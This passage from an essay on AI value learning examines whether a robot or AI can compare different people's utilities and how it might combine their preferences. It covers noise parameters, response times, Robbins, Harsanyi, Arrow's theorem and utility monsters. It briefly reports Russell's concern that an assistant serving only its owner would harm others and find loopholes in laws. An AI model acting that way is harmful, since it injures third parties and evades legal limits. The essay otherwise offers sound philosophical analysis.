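Even a perfect version of this experiment would show only how much each group shares, not which of the two agents behaves better or whether both should share more. Oliveira and colleagues recognise that an agent learning from a community could pick up its prejudices as easily as its generosity, and suggest filters to block discriminatory or illegal behaviour. Those filters would need a standard for telling prejudice from generosity, which the agent couldn't learn by copying what the community usually does.

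## Whether the utilities of different people can be compared

A robot that has learned what everyone in a household wants still has to decide what to do when their wishes conflict. Russell's simple example of a rule is to maximise the sum of everyone's utilities, but each person's utility has its own zero and unit, so adding them may make no more sense than adding a temperature in Celsius to one in Fahrenheit. Even Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher who made the greatest total happiness the aim of morality, had doubts about adding utilities. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Binmore, 2009) quotes his remark that you might as well "pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears".

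*Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* distinguishes comparisons of levels, such as "Anna is better off than Ben", from comparisons of differences, such as "Anna would gain more from this than Ben would lose". A robot needs to compare levels if it helps whoever is worst off, and differences if it adds up gains and losses.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic about such comparisons could argue as follows:

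1. What a machine does for one person usually affects other people.
2. When some people gain and others lose, the machine has to weigh the gains against the losses, which requires a common scale.
3. Behaviour reveals each person's utility only up to that person's own zero and unit.
4. No other evidence supplies a common scale.
5. So learning values from behaviour cannot tell a machine what to do for several people.

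Giving everyone their own machine is one way to resist the argument at the start. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of the last third of *Human Compatible*, reports that Russell rejects this because a powerful assistant that cared only about its owner would harm other people on the owner's behalf and find loopholes in laws meant to prevent it.

Even a machine with a single owner would have to make some comparisons. Pivato (2010) points out in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that therapy and education change what people want. Someone with depression may not want treatment but be glad of it a year later. Pivato argues that neither the earlier nor the later preferences should settle whether to make such a change. We have to ask whether the person would be better off before or after it, and this is much like comparing two different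 people.

The claim that a machine needs a common scale has clearer exceptions. If everyone prefers the same option, the machine can choose it without comparing utilities. Two flatmates who want different drinks can take turns, although taking turns ignores how much each person has at stake and would be a poor way to decide who gets an ambulance. Economists have also worked out rules for dividing goods so that nobody would prefer someone else's share. A machine could also compare incomes or access to health care, which people can measure without measuring anyone's mental state. But as Pivato notes, this replaces one problem of comparison with another. To say who is better off overall, the machine would have to combine health, wealth, freedom and friendship into one index, and people with different aims in life would want different indexes.

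The premise about behaviour is much harder to dispute, at least when behaviour means people's choices about their own lives. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, considers an observer who knows how someone would choose between any two options and between any two gambles. Even with this knowledge, which is far more than any robot will ever observe, the zero and unit of that person's utility would still be arbitrary.

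So the argument mostly depends on whether anything besides such choices could supply the scale. Even if nothing can, the conclusion is slightly too strong, because people could choose a scale and tell the machine to use it.

### One pot for Anna and Ben

This problem arises as soon as IRL combines what it has learned about two people. Suppose Anna and Ben have moved in together, and each morning their robot makes one pot of coffee or tea for them both. When they lived alone, Anna chose coffee 8 times in 10 and Ben chose tea 99 times in 100. In the noisy-choice model, Anna's preference for coffee is worth λ ln 4 and Ben's preference for tea is worth λ ln 99, where λ is each person's own noise parameter. The robot makes whichever drink gives the larger total utility.

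| Anna's λ | Ben's λ | Anna's preference for coffee | Ben's preference for tea | Drink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.39 | 4.60 | Tea |
| 2 | 1 | 2.77 | 4.60 | Tea |
| 4 | 1 | 5.55 | 4.60 | Coffee |
| 1 | ¼ | 1.39 | 1.15 | Coffee |

No record of Anna's and Ben's choices can show which row is right because, as with a single owner, multiplying Anna's rewards and her λ by four leaves every probability unchanged. This also holds for a long sequence of decisions, since the value of each later state grows by the same factor. The right decision depends only on the ratio of the two noise parameters. The robot should make coffee if Anna's λ is more than about 3.3 times Ben's.

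Setting λ to 1 only fixes the unit of utility for one person, but for two people it also assumes that whoever chooses more consistently cares more. That may be true of Anna and Ben, but it would be false if Anna loves coffee and chooses while half asleep, while Ben chooses out of habit and hardly notices what he drinks. Developers make the same interpersonal comparison when they fit one Bradley–Terry model to the choices of thousands of annotators, although it looks like a technical convenience.

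Some researchers let the noise differ from person to person. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes models that give each annotator a number for how closely their choices follow the reward, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets this number depend on the annotator's circumstances. These models can estimate the noise because they assume that everyone shares the same reward function. If one annotator chooses coffee 80% of the time and another 99%, this assumption implies that the first is noisier. Assuming the same λ for both would instead imply that the first cares less about coffee, and the choices alone can't show which assumption is right.

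### Ratings and response times

Asking Anna and Ben to rate each drink from 0 to 100 wouldn't give the robot a common scale for them. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) explains that one person may use only the scores from 0 to 10 and another only those from 90 to 100, even with the same instructions. *PEBS* (2026), which presents a way to adjust for such habits, notes that some annotators compress the scale while others stretch or shift it. A reward model fitted to all their scores together describes an average rater who may not resemble any of them.

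Ratings would be easier to compare if everyone agreed on what the two ends of the scale meant. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* suggests that this might happen in machine translation, where annotators could see one reference translation marked correct and another marked incorrect. Anna and Ben have no such shared reference points for drinks, because no drink is correct or incorrect.

The time that people take to choose is more promising evidence. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decision-making in psychology. In this model, a person's leaning between two options moves at random while they think, but drifts towards the better option at a speed v, which equals the difference in utility. They choose when their leaning reaches a threshold b in either direction.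 The probability that they choose the better option is

1 / (1 + exp(−2bv)).

This is the noisy-choice formula with λ = 1/(2b), so people with low thresholds choose faster and make more mistakes.

Timing Anna's and Ben's choices could therefore help the robot decide between the rows of the table. If Anna has the same threshold as Ben, the model predicts that she will take about twice as long as he does on average, because her preference is weaker. If her λ is four times his, her threshold is a quarter of his, and she will take only about an eighth as long.

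Echenique and colleagues prove that when annotators are anonymous and may each make only one choice, choices and response times together can reveal the group's average preference, but choices alone cannot. In tests on simulated data and on people's choices between sooner and later rewards, their method did as well as one that was given the true threshold. Developers don't yet record response times in the usual datasets, though it would take them very little effort.

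The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, which Echenique and colleagues acknowledge is equivalent to a common noise parameter. With many timed choices from each person, a robot could drop that assumption, but it would still need another, because multiplying Anna's drift, her threshold and the size of the random movements by the same number changes neither her choices nor her response times. The model assumes that the random movements are the same size for everyone. This is more specific than assuming "λ = 1", and perhaps more plausible, but it is still an interpersonal comparison.

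### Robbins's missing test

The best-known sceptic was the economist Lionel Robbins. In his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), he attacked a popular argument for taxing the rich, which held that an extra pound matters less to someone who already has many, so moving a pound from a rich person to a poor one increases total utility. Robbins accepted that each person values extra income less as they get richer, but he denied that this shows how the value of a pound to one person compares with its value to another.

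He supported this by comparing two disagreements. If we disagree about whether someone prefers one thing to another at certain prices, we can ask them or watch what they buy. But if we disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, asking them won't help, since each may claim to get more, and testing their blood "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction".

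Robbins also imagined a visitor from another civilisation who insists that members of his own caste get ten times as much satisfaction from an income as members of a lower one. We could call this claim hateful, but Robbins thought we could not show it to be false. He regarded the assumption that people have equal capacities for satisfaction as a convention, useful for public finance but not a scientific finding. He didn't believe it himself, and wrote that being told he was no more capable of satisfaction than his neighbour filled him "with unutterable fury".

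Kenneth Arrow went further than Robbins. List quotes his view that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Robbins did not dismiss such comparisons as meaningless in his later writing, as Mises Wire points out. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a 1938 comment, he called the practical implications of his disagreement with another economist "very slender". He objected to presenting a moral assumption as a result of economics.

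That objection applies to a machine that sets λ to 1 for everyone and reports the total. But Robbins asks for very direct evidence. Scientists accept many things they can't observe because those things best explain what they do observe, and we infer other people's feelings in much the same way.

### Similar people, similar feelings

The economist John Harsanyi defended comparing different people's utilities, writing in 1955 that if two people behave and react alike in every observable way, assuming a hidden difference between them is "a completely gratuitous hypothesis". A robot that saw Anna and Ben choose equally consistently, smile equally broadly and complain equally loudly would have no reason to think that one of them felt ten times as much as the other.

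List works out what this argument requires by supposing that the robot has far better measurements than it ever will, such as a reading of each person's facial expression or brain activity for every outcome. A sceptic can still claim that Anna feels ten times as much as Ben but shows only a tenth as much of it. To rule this out, the robot must assume that the same feeling produces the same reading in everybody. One could accept this as a fact about human bodies, adopt it as good scientific method, as Harsanyi did, or reject it.

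Adopting it seems reasonable for people who are alike. It is less helpful for Anna and Ben, who differ in how consistently they choose and may differ in how much they show their feelings. If Anna grew up in a family that hid its feelings, the robot should correct for that. But it can't know how much to correct without knowing how strongly she feels, which is what it was trying to find out.

List compares the problem to translation, following the philosopher W. V. Quine. A linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and Quine argued that no evidence about what the speakers say or do could settle which. Linguists still translate it as "rabbit", because this is simpler. List argues that some answers can be better than others even when the evidence leaves a question open.

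List also describes a way to create a common scale using only choices as evidence. People could agree on two conditions that matter morally, such as having almost nothing and having all that one could use, and stipulate that going from the first to the second is an equal gain for everyone. Suppose Anna's choices between gambles show that having coffee instead of tea is worth a ten-thousandth of that gain to her, and Ben's show that having tea instead of coffee is worth a twenty-thousandth to him. The robot should then make coffee. Both fractions come from behaviour, but treating the full gain as equal for everyone is a moral decision. That decision can be hard to make fairly, because the same resources may do much less for someone in constant pain. List allows the two conditions to differ from person to person, but then somebody has to decide which conditions count as equivalent.

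### Stretching everyone's utility from 0 to 1

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that anyone who equates well-being with satisfied preferences must assign 1 to the best thing in a person's ranking and 0 to the worst, with everything else in between.

This 0-to-1 rule produces a tie when applied to the two drinks alone. Anna gives coffee 1 and tea 0, and Ben gives tea 1 and coffee 0, so each drink totals 1. The noise parameter no longer matters, because each person's preferences are measured against their own range, which is in the same unit as those preferences.

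Some people favour the rule because it seems fair to give everyone the same range. Hausman instead argues that someone at the bottom of their ranking has no satisfaction of their preferences at all, and nobody can have less than none. So if we say that Ben's worst outcome is worse than Anna's, we must be thinking of something besides preferences, such as pain.

Applying the rule requires evidence of which outcomes a person ranks highest and lowest, and of where everything else lies between them. Choices between gambles could show where the other outcomes lie, but a robot in a kitchen never sees people choose between the best and worst lives they can imagine. If a person can always imagine something better, their ranking may also have no highest outcome to set at 1.

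If a robot applies the rule only to the options it has seen, the result depends on which options those are. Suppose Anna and Ben could also have cold water. If Anna likes coffee best and water least, with tea halfway between, her preference for coffee over tea shrinks from 1 to 0.5. If Ben finds water no worse than coffee, his preference for tea over coffee stays at 1. Tea now wins, even though neither would choose water. This is why Hausman's version covers everything the person has conceived of, not just what is available.

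But his version has an odd result too. Suppose Anna's life is 50 points above the worst life she can imagine and 50 below the best, so the rule puts her at 0.5. She then reads a novel about a life 200 points above the worst. Nothing else has changed, yet the rule now puts her at 0.25. If the novel had instead described a life worse than any she had imagined, the rule would have raised her score.

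Hausman concluded that the fault lies in the idea that well-being consists in satisfied preferences. In a 1996 reply, *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub summarises his argument in three claims: the 0-to-1 rule is the only way to compare preferences, the rule is unfair, and a conception of well-being that allows no ethically acceptable comparisons is untenable. She argues that Hausman fails to establish the first claim, and that his demand for acceptable comparisons, if correct, also counts against other plausible conceptions of well-being.

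If Hausman is right, a machine that uses IRL to learn only people's preferences can compare people only by an unfair rule. To compare them fairly, it would have to learn about something else, such as their health or feelings.

### Imagining being someone else

Harsanyi also suggested using one person's preferences to make the comparison. Suppose an observer has an equal chance of waking up as Anna, with all of Anna's tastes, or as Ben, with all of his. If the observer would rather find coffee in the pot, they must think Anna gains more from coffee than Ben loses. All these preferences belong to one person, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's method can put them on one scale.

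Nobody ever chooses between being Anna and being Ben, so the robot would have to ask people which they would rather be, and their answers might differ. Harsanyi thought that observers who knew enough psychology would agree, because the same general laws apply to everyone. Hausman replied that these laws may explain how someone's upbringing gave them a taste for coffee, but not whether their preferences are better satisfied than someone else's. A person might also prefer to be Anna because she is kind or brave, rather than because she is better off.

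Binmore calls a preference for being Anna with a cup of tea over being Ben with a cup of coffee an empathetic preference. It differs from sympathy because it doesn't require any concern for either person. In his theory of fairness, members of a society come to share empathetic preferences through cultural evolution, because a shared standard helps them agree on how to divide things without a fight. This makes comparisons between people's utilities facts about their society's conventions, which a machine could try to learn by observing how people settle everyday disputes.

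The machine would learn the society's standard, whether or not that standard was just. In Robbins's example, both castes might have grown up with the convention that the higher caste's comfort matters ten times as much. A machine that learned its comparisons from their settlements would apply the same factor of ten in its own decisions.

The economist Peter Hammond also looks for comparisons in people's choices, but in choices that affect others. A doctor who gives the last hospital bed to one patient rather than another has to treat that patient's need as greater. IRL can learn from such choices. In the cooking game, the reward inferred for the other cook having an onion measured how much a player valued the other cook's onion relative to their own.

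These choices are hard to interpret because they mix beliefs about who would benefit more with favouritism. A parent who gives the last slice of cake to the younger child may think that this child will enjoy it more, or may favour that child. Hammond doesn't see this mixture as an error, because he treats interpersonal comparisons as ethical judgements. On that view, a machine can learn comparisons from behaviour, but it is learning the ethics of the people it observes, including their favouritism.

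Binmore, Hammond and Harsanyi disagree about where comparisons of different people's utilities come from, but they agree that rational ethics depends on them. Binmore writes that if nobody could make such comparisons, rational ethics would have "little or no substantive content".

### Counting noticeable differences

The nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", a perfect instrument that would record how much pleasure someone was feeling at each moment, as Russell (2019) describes in *Human Compatible*. Since nobody had such an instrument, Edgeworth proposed measuring pleasure in just-noticeable differences. A just-noticeable difference is the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can detect, which he took to be equal for everyone.

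Some people still defend comparing happiness directly. Ng (1997) argues that economists were right to prefer objective concepts such as choice, but have taken this preference so far that they can no longer deal with many important problems.

We can use the noisy-choice model to work out what Edgeworth's unit would mean for IRL. Psychologists often say that someone can just notice a difference if they pick the greater of two things 75% of the time. If we apply the same standard to preferences, the odds are 3 to 1, so a just-noticeable difference in utility is λ ln 3, or about 1.10λ. Anna's preference for coffee is then worth ln 4 / ln 3 ≈ 1.26 units and Ben's preference for tea is worth ln 99 / ln 3 ≈ 4.18. λ cancels out, but only because the unit is larger for people who choose more randomly. The ratio of Ben's preference to Anna's is the same as it was with λ = 1 for both.

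Behaviour can therefore supply the number of units but can't show that each unit matters equally to different people. An expert taster may notice a hundred steps in quality between the worst wine in a shop and the best, where a beginner notices two. It would be strange to conclude that the expert gains fifty times as much from swapping the worst wine for the best.

### Rough comparisons

Most of these proposals aim for an exact scale, but many decisions don't require one. In Pivato's example, Zara and her family are healthy, comfortable and safe, while Juan and his family are in a concentration camp or dying of haemorrhagic fever. We can say that Zara is better off without saying by how much. If the two families lived in similar conditions, we might not be able to tell who was happier, and Pivato thinks we should accept this.

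The economist Amartya Sen had already suggested a way to use such rough judgements. He proposed allowing a range of weights for each person's gains and losses, and calling one option better only if it is better for every combination of weights within the range. As an example, he asked whether Nero gained more from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. If each of several hundred thousand Romans lost about as much as Nero gained, each by their own measure, his gain could outweigh their losses only if we counted it several hundred thousand times as heavily as anyone else's loss.

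Anna and Ben's robot can do the same. If it can establish that the ratio of Anna's λ to Ben's is between 0.5 and 2, it should make tea, since coffee is better only when the ratio is above 3.3. If it can establish only that the ratio is between 0.1 and 10, either drink could be better, and it would do well to alternate.

Pivato points out that people already compare themselves with their past and future selves, who may be quite different from them. Someone can say they enjoy the piano more now than they did as a teenager. People save money because they expect to need it more later, and some wish they could enjoy jazz or stop wanting cigarettes. Pivato argues that someone who can make these comparisons can probably also make some with other people, especially those who resemble them. In one of his models, each person compares accurately only within a small neighbourhood of similar minds, and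 a chain of overlapping neighbourhoods connects people who are very different.

A robot could observe people saving, borrowing and trying to quit smoking, but this behaviour may be unreliable evidence. Russell describes an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in which people held a hand in water for 60 seconds at 14°C, and on another occasion for 60 seconds at 14°C and then 30 more at 15°C. Most chose to repeat the longer session, although it included all the discomfort of the shorter one and more. If people can misjudge which of two experiences was worse a few minutes afterwards, their comparisons with their teenage selves may be badly wrong, though such errors would not make Juan better off than Zara.

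### The utility monster

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a being that got enormously more utility from our sacrifices than we lost by making them. A machine that maximised total utility would give this "utility monster" everything. The example is a useful test of ways to compare people's utilities, because a scale that too readily counts someone as a utility monster could lead a machine to sacrifice everyone else to that person.

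On Robbins's view, the problem doesn't arise, because nobody could ever show that someone was a utility monster. The same view also implies that nobody could show that Nero gained less than the other Romans lost.

A robot that sets λ to 1 for everyone would mistake some people for utility monsters. Someone who chose tea 9,999 times in 10,000 would have a preference worth 9.21, enough to outweigh six people like Anna. Someone who always chose tea would have a preference with no upper limit. Such people may only be stubborn, and once people understood how the robot worked, anyone could gain influence by always making the same choice. Counting just-noticeable differences has the same weakness, since it gives the same ratios.

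Hausman's rule excludes the classic utility monster, because nobody's utility can rise by more than 1. Yet it favours people who care about very little. If a flatmate only wanted to drink tea, getting tea would take them from 0 to 1. Anna, who also cares about her health, her friends and her work, would lose only a tiny fraction of her range by going without coffee.

Rough comparisons and Harsanyi's argument from similarity deal with the monster better. Both leave room for some people to feel things more strongly than others, but nothing we observe suggests that anyone feels them thousands of times more strongly. Barta (2024), in *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, quotes Derek Parfit's similar reply that the monster's life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as that of the luckiest person we know, which we can't begin to imagine. Barta answers that the mere possibility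 of a monster is a problem for the theory, and that people may one day create artificial beings of this kind. Their designers might be able to inspect their minds, which would remove the usual excuse that nobody can measure what they feel.

Part of what seems monstrous about Nozick's utility monster has little to do with comparing utilities. Barta imagines giants who get twice as much nourishment from each pound of food as miniature people do. If there is enough food for everyone to eat their fill, serving the giants first for a while seems harmless. It would seem much worse if the miniature people never got anything. In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell changes Nozick's example so that the monster starts out in terrible suffering, and suggests that our intuitions may reverse. Helping it first may look like ordinary compassion, even though it gains just as much from each sacrifice as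 Nozick's monster does. So even a perfect scale for comparing people's utilities would leave open how much a machine should take from some people to benefit others.

### Russell's answer

According to a reader's summary of *Human Compatible*, Russell wants machines to take account of everyone's preferences and maximise an average, or some other linear combination, of them. He concedes that we would need to understand much better how to compare one person's preferences with another's before we could build such a machine.

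The concession is large because a linear combination multiplies each person's utility by a weight before adding up the results, and those weights determine how one person's utility compares with another's. Better psychology could narrow the range of plausible weights. If scientists found that pleasure and pain affected nearly all human brains on a similar scale, thousandfold differences would be very hard to believe. But a brain measurement could establish an exact weight only for someone who already accepted List's assumption that the same reading means the same feeling in everyone.

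Russell usually deals with a robot's ignorance by having it keep learning from what people do, but this also works less well here. The robot could watch Ben choose drinks for ten years and still be just as unsure how much his preference matters compared with Anna's. To learn more, it would have to use other evidence, such as response times, expressions of feeling or the choices people make for each other, and each of these requires an assumption that the robot can't check.

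How much this matters depends on the decision. The catastrophes that worry Russell most would be bad for nearly everyone, so any plausible weights would count against them. Anna and Ben can agree on a rule for the teapot themselves. The hard cases are public decisions in which many people gain a little and a few lose a lot. Suppose a machine advises a city on a new road that would save 10,000 commuters some time, worth 1 unit to each, but deprive 500 residents of some sleep, worth 10 units to each. If the units count equally, the gain is 10,000 and the loss is 5,000, which favours the road. If the residents' unit is really worth three times the commuters', the loss is 15,000 and outweighs the gain. The machine could not learn which total to use from any record of how the commuters travel or where the residents choose to live, so the city would have to decide on the weights itself.

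## Combining the preferences of many people

Suppose the city refuses to choose weights for its commuters and residents. Its machine has inferred a utility function for each of the 10,500 people but has no common scale for comparing them. It can still use the Pareto principle, which ranks one option above another if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the other. If some residents want a quieter road surface and nobody else minds, the machine can recommend that surface. The principle can't decide whether to build the road, because the commuters want it and the residents don't. In *Modern utilitarianism*, Broome calls a theory that relies only on this principle "a very weak and fairly useless moral theory", because the principle's condition is so rarely met. He also thinks economists naturally end up with this theory if they measure well-being only by preferences and find that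 preferences give them no way to compare people.

### Voting and Arrow's theorem

A vote can settle more questions than the Pareto principle, and it needs only each person's ranking of the options. Suppose Carla moves in with Anna and Ben, and the robot can now make coffee, tea or cocoa for all three.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Coffee | Tea | Cocoa |
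| Ben | Tea | Cocoa | Coffee |
| Carla | Cocoa | Coffee | Tea |

Anna and Carla prefer coffee to tea, Anna and Ben prefer tea to cocoa, and Ben and Carla prefer cocoa to coffee. Whichever drink the robot makes, two of the three people would have preferred the same other drink.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this is not just a weakness of majority voting. If there are at least three options and a finite number of people, no method of turning their rankings into a group ranking meets all of these conditions:

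- It gives a complete and transitive group ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single person's preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

Suppose the flatmates, as a group, rank tea above cocoa because Anna and Ben both do. If the group ranks coffee at least as high as tea, it must rank coffee above cocoa, although only Anna does. If it ranks tea above coffee, it agrees only with Ben. Either way, one person prevails over the other two on a pair of options. Arrow showed that, under his conditions, a person who can do this for one pair can do it for every pair.

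Arrow assumed that the method has only rankings to work with. Measuring everyone's utilities on a common scale would relax that assumption. If Carla's preference for cocoa were much stronger than the other preferences, the robot could add up the utilities and make cocoa. Adding never produces a cycle, because each drink gets a single total. The comparison between coffee and tea would still depend only on how much each person values those two drinks.

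Without a common scale, a robot that has used IRL to learn the utility function of everyone in the household can combine their preferences no better than one that has only their rankings. Under independence, when the robot compares coffee with tea, it can use only each person's utilities for those two drinks. Anna's might be 3 for coffee and 1 for tea. Since her zero and unit are arbitrary, her utilities could equally well be 300 and 299, so the robot learns only that she prefers coffee.

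The robot could give up independence. Hausman's 0-to-1 rule does this, which is why adding cold water to the options could change whether Anna and Ben got coffee or tea. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, find that a problem like Arrow's also arises when a common scale is built by asking people whether they would rather be Anna or Ben, because people's answers may differ and have to be combined. They also recommend giving up independence.

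### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi took a different approach, using gambles instead of simple rankings. His theorem concerns a fixed group of people who agree about the probabilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, present a version with three assumptions:

- Each person's ranking of gambles satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions.
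- The group's ranking of gambles satisfies them too.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, the group ranks it at least as high. If it is also better for someone, the group ranks it higher.

It follows that the group ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities, with a positive weight for each person:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

This is the kind of linear combination that Russell wants machines to maximise.

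Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the two-person case without difficult mathematics, and their proof is easy to adapt to an example about breakfast. Suppose Anna and Ben both like pancakes best and dry toast least, so for each of them pancakes have a utility of 1 and toast has a utility of 0. Anna finds porridge as good as an 80% chance of pancakes and a 20% chance of toast, so its utility to her is 0.8. Eggs have a utility of 0.6 to Ben. Let G(x, y) be the value to the group of Anna getting x and Ben getting y, with G(toast, toast) = 0 and G(pancakes, pancakes) = 1.

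Now consider two ways of using a coin toss. In one, heads gives Anna porridge and Ben eggs, and tails gives them both toast. In the other, heads gives Anna porridge and Ben toast, and tails gives Anna toast and Ben eggs. Anna has a 50% chance of porridge either way, and Ben has a 50% chance of eggs. Both are indifferent, so the group must be too:

½G(porridge, eggs) + ½G(toast, toast) = ½G(porridge, toast) + ½G(toast, eggs).

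Since G(toast, toast) is 0, the value of serving both dishes is the value of serving Anna's alone plus the value of serving Ben's alone.

The next step puts a value on each dish. Replacing Anna's porridge with an 80% chance of pancakes makes no difference to her, and Ben has toast in both cases. So if w is the value of G(pancakes, toast), G(porridge, toast) must be 0.8w. In the same way, if v is the value of G(toast, pancakes), G(toast, eggs) is 0.6v. Therefore

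G(porridge, eggs) = 0.8w + 0.6v.

The same argument with pancakes for both shows that w + v = 1, but the theorem does not determine how to divide the 1 between w and v. If the robot has time to cook only one dish, it should make Anna's porridge if w is more than 3/7 and Ben's eggs if w is less.

If the city accepts the theorem's assumptions and gives all commuters the same weight, it must count ten thousand equal gains as exactly ten thousand times as much as one. It can't say that a minute saved matters less once thousands of other commuters have already saved one.

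Critics are most likely to question the coin toss. With the first gamble, Anna and Ben either both get a cooked breakfast or both get toast. With the second, one of them always gets toast while the other gets something better. People who value equality for its own sake may prefer the first gamble even though Anna and Ben are both indifferent. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves mentions this as a principled reason to reject the third assumption.

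In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond questioned the second assumption, that a group should follow the same rules for gambles as an individual. If w is 3/7, the group is indifferent between cooking for Anna, cooking for Ben and tossing a coin to decide. Many people would say tossing the coin is fairer. A machine that maximises a weighted sum of utilities can take account of this only if Anna and Ben care about how it decides.

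### What the weights mean

Harsanyi thought his theorem supported a form of utilitarianism even if nobody could compare different people's well-being. He pointed out that a rational person has to act as if they assigned a probability to every hypothesis, however little evidence they have. He argued that a rational and impartial person likewise has to act as if they could compare utilities.

A robot that satisfies the theorem's assumptions also has weights, even if no programmer wrote them. An observer could estimate them by running IRL on the robot's choices, such as whose breakfast it cooks when it has time to make only one.

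John Broome thinks that choosing the weights is itself a way of comparing people's benefits. When we judge that it would be better to cook Anna's porridge than Ben's eggs, he thinks we are also judging that Anna would benefit more, rather than measuring the two benefits first and then weighing them. If he is right, the robot has no fact to discover about which benefit is larger, apart from the ethical judgement about which matters more. This makes the robot's task clearer but no easier, because people disagree about such judgements.

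Other philosophers have argued that interpersonal comparisons of well-being follow from the theorem. But Nebel (2022), in *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, sides with Harsanyi, arguing that the theorem neither requires comparisons nor produces them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree, and say that adding different people's goods directly would be as nonsensical as adding lengths to masses. The theorem's weights convert each person's utility to the group's scale, and the theorem adds the resulting values.

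Writing the result as an unweighted sum doesn't make it impartial, because the unit of Anna's utility is arbitrary and doubling all her utilities has the same effect as doubling her weight. Greaves accepts the criticism that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

Impartiality needs a further principle, and according to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk the natural one is that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in which person has which level of well-being. Suppose the robot knew that Anna with porridge was as well off as Ben with eggs, and that they were equally badly off with toast. Then serving only Anna's porridge must be as good as serving only Ben's eggs, so 0.8w = 0.6v and w = 3/7. The robot could work out the weights just by knowing when two people are equally well off, without separately measuring how much each would gain. But people's behaviour alone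 doesn't reveal when they are equally well off, as the previous section explained.

### Is the sum a sum of well-being?

The economist Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that a sum of utilities need not be a sum of well-being, and John Weymark later developed the objection. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method assigns utilities that predict a person's choices between gambles. If these utilities were the square root of well-being, doubling someone's well-being would raise their utility by only 41%.

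A group that maximises total well-being treats inequality differently from one that maximises the sum of the square roots of each person's well-being. Giving two people 5 units each produces the same total, 10, as giving one person 10 and the other none. But the sum of the square roots is about 4.47 for the equal outcome and 3.16 for the unequal one. Maximising that sum gives extra weight to people who are badly off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with maximising either sum.

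The theorem connects views about inequality with attitudes to risk. In the square-root example, a person would rather have 5 units for certain than toss a coin for 10 or nothing. Broome explains in *General and Personal Good* that prioritarianism goes with avoiding risks to well-being, and utilitarianism with being neutral about them. Getting from the theorem to utilitarianism would require arguing that a person should always be willing to toss a coin between doubling their well-being and losing it all. Broome finds this implausible at first sight, according to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk.

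Greaves replies that Sen's objection assumes "twice as much well-being" already had a definite meaning. She compares the phrase to saying that one box is twice the size of another, which could refer to its height, its volume or the area of one face. If earlier utilitarians had never settled what they meant, Harsanyi was entitled to choose a definition and see what followed. She calls the objection "a semantic storm in a teacup". Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) also defend the theorem's relevance to utilitarianism against Sen.

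A machine would still have to choose what to measure. Suppose a patient says that two years with a bad back are as good as one healthy year. Health economists sometimes use such answers to measure well-being. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1, this answer gives life with a bad back a value of 0.5. The same patient might refuse an operation that would either cure or kill them unless the chance of a cure was at least 80%, which gives a value of 0.8. Curing the patient is worth 0.5 by the first method and 0.2 by the second. If treating somebody else is worth 0.3 and only one of them can be treated, the choice of method determines which one it is.

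Harsanyi's assumptions imply that the machine should add up the numbers from the gambles, so anyone who thinks it should add up the numbers from the question about years instead must reject one of those assumptions. Even if Greaves is right that the dispute about "well-being" is about words, the machine's designers still have to decide how to treat risk.

### When people have different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees about the probabilities. If people don't, they can all want the same thing because some of them are mistaken. Suppose Anna prefers coffee and is 90% sure that it will rain on Saturday, while Ben prefers tea and is 90% sure that it won't. The robot could alternate coffee and tea for the next month, or it could make coffee all month if Saturday is wet and tea all month if it is dry. If each of them values their favourite drink at 1 and the other at 0, both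 expect an average of 0.9 per drink from letting the weather decide and only 0.5 from alternating.

Under the Pareto principle, the robot should accept the bet. But whatever the weather, one of them will spend a month drinking something they don't like. With equal weights, the total is 1 for both options, so a robot that used its own weather forecast would see no advantage in the bet. Greaves cites an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have the final say over their own tastes, but that their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference.

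The AI researcher Andrew Critch worked out in 2017 what happens if a machine defers to those beliefs anyway. He considered two parties deciding whether to build a machine together. They want a policy that neither could improve on, by their own expectations, without making it worse for the other. Such a policy maximises

w_A E_A[u_A] + w_B E_B[u_B],

where E_A is an average calculated with Anna's probabilities and E_B an average calculated with Ben's.

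Critch found that the effective weights then change with events. After each observation, the machine multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person had given to what happened. If Anna and Ben start with equal weights and it rains on Saturday, the ratio becomes 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1 in Anna's favour. If they make the same forecasts the following week and it rains again, the ratio rises to 81 to 1. A Bayesian robot uses the same calculation to update its confidence in two hypotheses, but here it determines how much each person's wishes count.

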